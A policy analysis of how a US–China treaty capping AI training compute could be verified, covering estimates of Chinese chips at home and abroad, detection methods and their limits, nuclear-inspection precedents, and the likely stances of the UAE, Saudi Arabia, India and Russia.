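### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Chinese companies also own or rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that they can remotely use about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Much of this is in Southeast Asia, including a large cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk calls this estimate "the mother of all uncertainties". Adding the estimate to ChinaTalk's figures for chips in China gives a total of 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article based its estimate on how much compute Chinese models need and arrived at almost the same number. That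 is encouraging, but both estimates are so uncertain that they could agree by chance.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips in foreign data centres for large training runs, because of delays in sending data between countries. A reader's comment disputes this and is probably right, because the chips mostly need fast connections to each other, and developers in China can manage a run over an ordinary link.

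Chinese companies own some of the chips outright. Feith told senators that a gap in American rules had apparently let Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips for months. The Commerce Department said on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

A treaty has to decide which country declares chips that are owned, hosted and used in different countries. Suppose an American cloud company owns 100,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to ByteDance. Malaysia could declare them because it hosts them, the United States because the owner is American, or China because the user is Chinese. If the treaty left this open, two governments might count the same chips, or none might count them because each assumed another had.

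If a treaty only capped training, it would hardly matter which country listed a cluster, as long as one did. Under national ceilings, the choice could move a million H100-equivalents from one country's total to another's. The most practical rule would probably be that the host country declares the chips and admits inspectors, with the owner and main customers listed on separate lines. If the host had not joined the treaty, the owner's government would have to declare the chips instead.

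### Checking what China declares

China would first declare its chips, probably using the national computing platform in its five-year plan. Inspectors would then look for any chips missing from the declaration.

Sales records come next because they cover the most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million are the 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million elsewhere. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

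Sellers' checks can also fail. A Chinese appliance company placed a $120 million order so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

Inspectors would need records from factories in China to count Chinese-made chips, and even honest records leave room for error. Based on the figures for the Ascend 950, a month's supply of 60,000 wafers yields about 1.5 million chips if 35% of the dies work. If 40% worked, there would be 210,000 more chips, equivalent to about 105,000 H100s. A government could therefore hide a very large cluster by slightly understating its yield. Inspectors would have to test the yield themselves and compare the number of chips with deliveries of memory.

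Electricity use is harder to disguise. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings falls after hours. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also run around the clock, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power data would lead to false alarms. A cluster of 100 H100s would be hard to pick out because it uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. The data would also have to come from Chinese utilities, so Beijing could alter them.

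Satellites can look for data centres without China's cooperation. In the main test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Large sites stand out because of their cooling. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

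Epoch AI used images, company disclosures and local filings to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. It judged which buildings were running from blurred fan blades, water vapour over the cooling towers and cars parked outside. Images can't identify the chips inside, though. If they were Nvidia B200s, the same 170 megawatts could support about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts also knew where to look because Huawei didn't hide the site. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats published data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, partly because China discloses so little.

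Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers may reveal chips that cameras miss. Smuggled chips pass through brokers, installers and repair engineers, and sellers have to advertise. In 2024 a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reached 25 of more than 70 sellers. A secret state project could choose its staff more carefully, and a small site needs few staff, so these methods would probably uncover more private chips than government ones.

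Inspectors who visit a site can count the chips and check each chip's model, but first they need to know which site to visit. If a hidden cluster were in one of 1,000 suspicious buildings and inspectors could visit 100 of them a year at random, they would have a 10% chance of finding it in the first year. The earlier checks therefore matter mainly because they shorten the list of suspicious buildings.

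Combining methods improves the chance of finding a site, but by less than it would if the methods were independent. Five independent methods that each had a 50% chance of finding a site would together find it 97% of the time. But a small site uses less power, needs less cooling and employs fewer people, so most of the methods fail together.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could still detect most sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If a government did try, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also note that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public research suggests. Newer chips make detection harder. A B200 needs only a little over half as much power as an H100 for the same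 computing speed, so a site just under 10 megawatts can now hold many more H100-equivalents.

### What a missed remainder could do

If inspectors found 97% of 3 million H100-equivalents, they would have done remarkably well, and about 90,000 would still be missing. At 40% utilisation, even 10,000 would reach 10^25 FLOP in

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. A hidden cluster of 100,000 would reach 10^26 in the same time.

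| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times. Better methods would also make the same hidden chips more dangerous. If the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, after two years 10,000 H100-equivalents could do what 90,000 can do today.

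A lower cap on training compute requires a more complete count. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would need to find clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, which satellites would probably miss. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10^25 FLOP, and *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre both propose 10^27. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, though one of 100,000 would need only about 293 days. A higher cap would be easier to verify, but it would also let every country legally train models that the MIRI draft forbids.

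### Two first declarations

Nuclear inspectors have faced similar problems with first inventories. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that October, without revealing that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the declared uranium didn't seem to match what the country's enrichment plant should have produced. South Africa gave them old operating records and wide access to its sites, and President de Klerk disclosed the bombs in March 1993. Later that year the agency concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with the plant's output.

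North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Chemical analysis suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed what looked like hidden waste stores. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

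Both declarations looked wrong at first, so a discrepancy in China's chip count would not prove cheating. China's response to the discrepancy would be more informative. South Africa had already decided to give up its bombs, so it had little reason to obstruct inspectors. China might have more reason to do so if it still hoped to build superintelligence.

Chips would also be harder to check than nuclear material. Inspectors can tell from plutonium's chemistry when it was separated, but they can't tell from a chip how many others its factory made. Inspectors took about two years to check South Africa's small nuclear programme. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to register their clusters. At this year's rate, Chinese factories would make about 360,000 more H100-equivalents in that time, so inspectors would have to start tracking new chips before they finished counting the old ones.

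### Counting American chips

China would want the same assurance about the United States, which has far more chips to count. The five largest American cloud and internet companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. A count that missed 1% of this compute would leave out 140,000 H100-equivalents, more than the largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider.

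America's chips are easier to trace in some ways, because most belong to listed companies that publish their spending. But Epoch AI can't fully break down the roughly one-quarter of Nvidia compute that belongs to smaller owners, including dozens of specialised cloud companies. The rule for declaring ByteDance's chips in Malaysia would also apply to the chips in Google's and Microsoft's data centres abroad. Chinese inspectors would probably worry most about military and intelligence sites, where the US government would be least willing to let them count chips.

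## The Gulf states, India and Russia

A full count of American and Chinese chips would still miss those that other countries own or host. Some of these countries are swing states, whose alignment could noticeably strengthen or weaken a compute regime that the two largest powers accept. A swing state can host large data centres, resell or reroute chips, give the regime legitimacy or deny it, and shelter a project it forbids.

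| Country | Hosting | Reselling or rerouting | Legitimacy | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | High: 5 gigawatts planned | Medium: reports in 2022 of chips passed to China | Low: small and close to Washington | Medium: rich, but American firms should run most sites |
| Saudi Arabia | High: 3 gigawatts planned by 2030 | Unclear: no known large case, but Huawei is still in its phone networks | Medium: influence among Arab and Muslim countries | Medium: rich, but reliant on American chips |
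| India | Medium and rising | Medium: an Indian company reportedly sent AI servers to Russia | High: the most populous country and a voice for poorer ones | Low: its largest data centres will mostly serve American firms |
| Russia | Low: few chips | Low: mostly a destination for rerouted chips | High, as a spoiler: a veto at the UN Security Council | High: secretive and protected by nuclear weapons |

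These scores are rough judgements, and the shelter scores are the least certain because no country has yet had a forbidden AI project to hide.

### Data centres and chips in the Gulf

The UAE has the biggest plans. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments unveiled a 5-gigawatt data centre campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described as the largest outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that one gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 chips. If each chip had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's B300 does, the finished campus would have the equivalent of about 6 million H100s, twice the estimate for all of China at the end of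 2026.

Very little of the campus exists yet. As of September, its first 200 megawatts were due to open by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 megawatts in 2026. Microsoft has its own data centres in the country, with American licences for chips equivalent to 81,900 of Nvidia's older A100s, or about 26,000 H100s.

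Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, aims for 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). Humain and its partner DataVolt have started building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). In October, Humain expanded its Nvidia deal by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

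Washington was slow to release the chips. Malay Mail (2025) reported a preliminary deal to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The US had earlier considered about 100,000 a year. Some American officials thought the larger deal secured too little on China in return and lacked detailed security conditions, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

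In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that it did not publish. That is a small number for a planned gigawatt campus, but at 40% utilisation, 35,000 of these chips could reach the MIRI draft's training cap of 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours, and 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

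### How much control Washington has kept

The United States has used chips to pull the Gulf away from China before. The American Security Project describes reports from 2022 that G42 was passing advanced American chips to China, some of which were allegedly used to improve missiles. Washington then pressed G42 to give up its Chinese business. According to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged as the newest battleground* (2026), the November 2025 approvals came only after G42 had cut ties with Huawei and sold its stake in ByteDance, and Humain had promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

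The break is incomplete. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that Huawei still supplies part of Saudi Arabia's 5G network, and that a university in Abu Dhabi worked with G42 to build a reasoning model on Alibaba's open-source Qwen. Using a Chinese model threatens a compute limit much less than sending chips to China does, but it shows that Gulf developers can work with either American or Chinese technology if the other country becomes difficult to deal with.

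Because the Gulf states depend on American chips, Washington could press them to join a treaty by refusing to supply replacements to any government that stayed out. It could also apply the treaty directly to American cloud companies, which would own most of the chips under the 2025 plan. G42's own share would be 100,000 chips a year, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, so inspectors would need access to its sites too.

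G42 is already testing a system that the UAE Embassy calls a "Common Operating Picture". According to the embassy, it uses cryptography to track work on G42's clusters and lets American officials check in real time who is using the chips. If it works as described, it goes well beyond any monitoring the United States and China have agreed to between themselves. But it is voluntary, and Chinese inspectors would hardly accept a system whose results only American officials could see.

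The Trump administration gave up much of its legal control over chip exports to the UAE in July 2026. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that a new rule moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies. Emirati companies no longer needed individual approval to buy advanced chips, and the security conditions on earlier shipments did not apply to new ones. Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade at the time.

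The November 2026 rule restored part of this control by requiring licences to supply data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster explains that sites sharing their workload over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several buildings. But the rule depends on what the supplier knows. It also doesn't restrict what an Emirati company does with its own chips, whereas a training cap would have to.

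### Money, energy and the war with Iran

The Gulf states have a lot to bargain with. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, though its annual GDP is only about $540 billion (Fortune, 2025). The seven largest Gulf funds supplied 43% of the money that sovereign investors deployed worldwide in 2025, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. Qatar produces over a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and much of the gas that Taiwan burns for electricity.

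Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in exchange for the July upgrade, and no visible concessions on China or Russia. It notes that the UAE had strongly supported Washington in the Iran war, and that G42's royal owner has financial ties to the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. A government that can get chips this way has less reason to accept inspectors in exchange.

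The war, which began in February 2026, has recently damaged the Gulf's plans more than export controls have. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran later published a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. Just Security reports that missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. It calculates that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States, given a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs and an annual insurance premium of 0.5%.

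The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the campus across the country, protect it with air defences and build some of it underground. They are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data. Dispersing and burying the facilities makes sense during a war, but it would make a limit on computing power harder to verify. Inspectors could watch a single 26-square-kilometre campus from above, but a secret cluster would be easier to hide among scattered, partly buried sites.

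### India's objection to two-tier rules

India has few chips for a country of 1.4 billion people. Its government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion, and subsidises private providers so that start-ups and universities can rent chips for under a dollar an hour. By the end of 2025 the programme offered about 38,000 chips. These are of different types and spread across different companies, but if they were all as fast as an H100 and worked as one cluster, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 19 hours.

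Foreign companies will probably add far more. Google is investing about $15 billion in a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and India has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers around the world from Indian data centres. A global compute limit would need to cover these sites, though the US government could regulate many of them through their American owners.

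India used its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 to press for wider access to AI. The summit's voluntary declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed, called for affordable access to basic AI resources. India could agree to ban superintelligence without contradicting that position, but it would find it much harder to accept a regime that rationed chips to poorer countries.

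India also signed the Pax Silica declaration during the summit, two months after Washington left it out of the launch, though the declaration commits it to very little. ORF Middle East, a think tank in Dubai, argues that India and the Gulf states adjusted their AI strategies assuming Washington would keep advanced chips from China. Washington then approved sales of the H200 to China. ORF Middle East thinks these countries may reasonably ask what they gained from their concessions, and suggests that India and the Gulf could form a "third pole" in AI.

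India's record on nuclear weapons is the strongest evidence of how it might react to a compute limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. China had tested one in 1964 and India had not, so to join, India would have had to renounce nuclear weapons for good while its rival kept them. India has always refused to join and calls the treaty discriminatory. It conducted its first test in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

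The MIRI draft would place India in a similar position. China would have a veto on the Executive Council from the start, and India might have no seat. The Council could expand, but Scher and colleagues think the agreement works best if few governments have to approve changes. India would probably demand a seat, and China might resist. It has already blocked India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear exports.

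India has accepted some arms limits. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all members, including the great powers. India declared a stockpile in 1997 and destroyed it by 2009. An equal cap on training would more closely resemble that ban, while unequal national ceilings on chips would resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In 2008 the United States persuaded other nuclear suppliers to resume trade with India. In return India opened its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its military ones closed. Indian negotiators might ask for the same arrangement for AI. That would leave a large gap in the limit, because a military cluster can train the same models as a civilian one.

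### Russia's few chips and its veto

Russia's AI industry is small and short of hardware. About 100,000 technology workers left the country in 2022, according to its digital minister. When Russia invaded Ukraine that year, its most powerful supercomputer was the internet company Yandex's Chervonenkis, which had 1,592 A100s, or about 500 H100-equivalents. Even so, Chervonenkis alone could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two months at 40% utilisation.

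Sanctions have not completely cut Russia off from advanced chips. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia over five months. These servers usually contain eight H100s or similar chips, so the shipments may have included almost 9,000 AI chips. Together, those chips would have more than 15 times the computing power of Chervonenkis. China is an even more important supply route. American officials said it provided about 90% of Russia's imported microelectronics in 2023.

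The November rule also applies to data centres abroad that serve Russian companies, since Russia is on the same American list of arms-embargoed countries as China. But it can't stop Russians from renting Huawei chips in China. If China joined a compute regime, it could close that route far more effectively than Washington can.

Russia is a founding signatory of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so it is already part of Beijing's plans for governing AI. It also gained some diplomatic standing on 19 November, when Trump, Xi and Putin held the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that they issued a "Declaration Toward Peace", which analysts found vague. The article mentions no AI commitment in the declaration.

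Russia could best obstruct a limit on AI computing power through the UN Security Council. If the United States and China agreed on a limit and asked the UN to endorse it, Russia could veto the resolution or demand concessions on Ukraine-related sanctions. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although it had voted for those sanctions. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up a monitoring team outside the UN. Countries could monitor a compute limit the same way, but the limit would then lack the legitimacy that China wants from the UN.

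Russia could also host AI projects run by outsiders. It has cheap energy, remote sites and a nuclear arsenal that would make anyone hesitate to attack a data centre there. It lacks the chips, so developers would have to bring their own. Moving 10,000 chips to Russia would be difficult if the United States and China were both watching for them, but much easier if one of them helped.

### Whether other states would follow a joint lead

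Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract "nearly all other states". The coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and would sanction governments that still refused to join. Scher and colleagues also assume that other leaders will come to see the danger of superintelligence for themselves.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the prediction about numbers. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together despite the Cold War, and about 190 countries eventually joined, most of which had no serious weapons programme to give up. But China and France, both nuclear powers, did not join until 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. Of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal.

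A compute regime would have less time and could allow fewer exceptions. Suppose that 20 countries besides the United States and China could obtain enough chips for a dangerous project, and that each had a 95% chance of joining. If they decided independently, there would be only a 36% chance that all 20 would join. But their decisions would affect one another. If the United States and China led jointly, other countries could rush to join, but one important refusal could also encourage others to refuse.

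The assumption looks strongest for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both need foreign chips, and with China inside the regime, they could not turn to Huawei if Nvidia stopped selling to them. India would probably join eventually if the cap applied equally and it had a real say in the rules. Russia is the most doubtful case. The United States already sanctions it heavily, so further American penalties would add little, and Beijing would have to apply most of the pressure. China has been reluctant to press Russia over Ukraine, but it might do more to prevent something it believed could destroy China.

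An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover most of the chip supply, even before every other government had joined. A government that stayed out would depend on old or smuggled chips.

### If only one of the two powers joined

A limit that bound only the United States or only China would give swing states much more freedom to act. No government has said what it would do in either case, so the table gives predictions based on each government's present interests.

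| Country | If only the United States joined | If only China joined |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Would accept limits on American chips at first, then look for Chinese ones | Would keep building with American companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Much the same, with an easier return to Huawei | Would keep building with American companies |
| India | Would refuse a binding cap while China raced | Would stay out and seek more American investment |
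| Russia | Would stay out and work with China | Would stay out, but could lose its main supplier |

The Gulf states would have a slower alternative if Washington tried to bind them alone. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* argues that they could still pursue their AI ambitions through a longer and more complex route involving Beijing. Huawei can't yet meet demand in China, so it could not soon supply enough chips for a 5-gigawatt campus, but it might within several years if Chinese memory production grows quickly.

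If China alone stopped, the Gulf would have almost no reason to do the same. Chinese restrictions would barely affect its supply of Nvidia chips, and American companies would still want its land and power. Chinese developers might move there. MIRI warns that companies and governments inside an agreement could secretly send research to countries outside it, and that even a few researchers who moved could help those countries disproportionately. The UAE is well placed to receive them because its AI industry already depends on recruiting from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workers were educated there. The war makes that recruitment harder for now.

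### When a few chips are enough

A country with fewer than 100 H100s could break the MIRI draft's cap within about a year, but the resulting model would be far weaker than today's best models. The number of chips a country needs to build something dangerous matters more, and that number falls as training methods improve.

A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 40,000 H100s one year to complete. The table shows how the number of chips shrinks if the FLOP needed either keep falling by two-thirds a year or, because of restrictions on research, fall by only one-third a year.

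| Years of progress | H100s needed if FLOP fall by two-thirds a year | H100s needed if FLOP fall by one-third a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 13,300 | 26,700 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 17,800 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 11,900 |
| 5 | 165 | 5,300 |

The chips that Russia may have received through India would be enough for a model as capable as Grok 4 after about 17 months of progress at the faster rate, or almost four years at the slower rate.

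Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to train superintelligence. If it would take 100 times as much as Grok 4 with today's methods, a one-year run would now require about 4 million H100s, more than any country in this section has. After five years of fast progress in training methods, 16,500 would be enough, so Russia could become a threat with a few more successful smuggling operations. After five years of slow progress, the run would still need about 530,000, which a large Gulf campus could supply but Russia probably could not. Restrictions on research therefore affect which countries could threaten a regime.

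A country with few chips would also struggle to discover better methods, because researchers need compute for experiments. It would depend on published work, stolen code, foreign recruits or AI systems that can do research with fewer experiments. MIRI expects this to take a rogue state many years, but that looks less certain now that AI does part of the research at leading companies, because a country that obtained one of their models would also obtain some of its research ability.

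A government could also take a shortcut by starting from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and paying only for the additional training. A single server with eight H100s would exceed the MIRI draft's limit on such training, 10^23 FLOP, in about a year, and its owner would not have to register a server that small.
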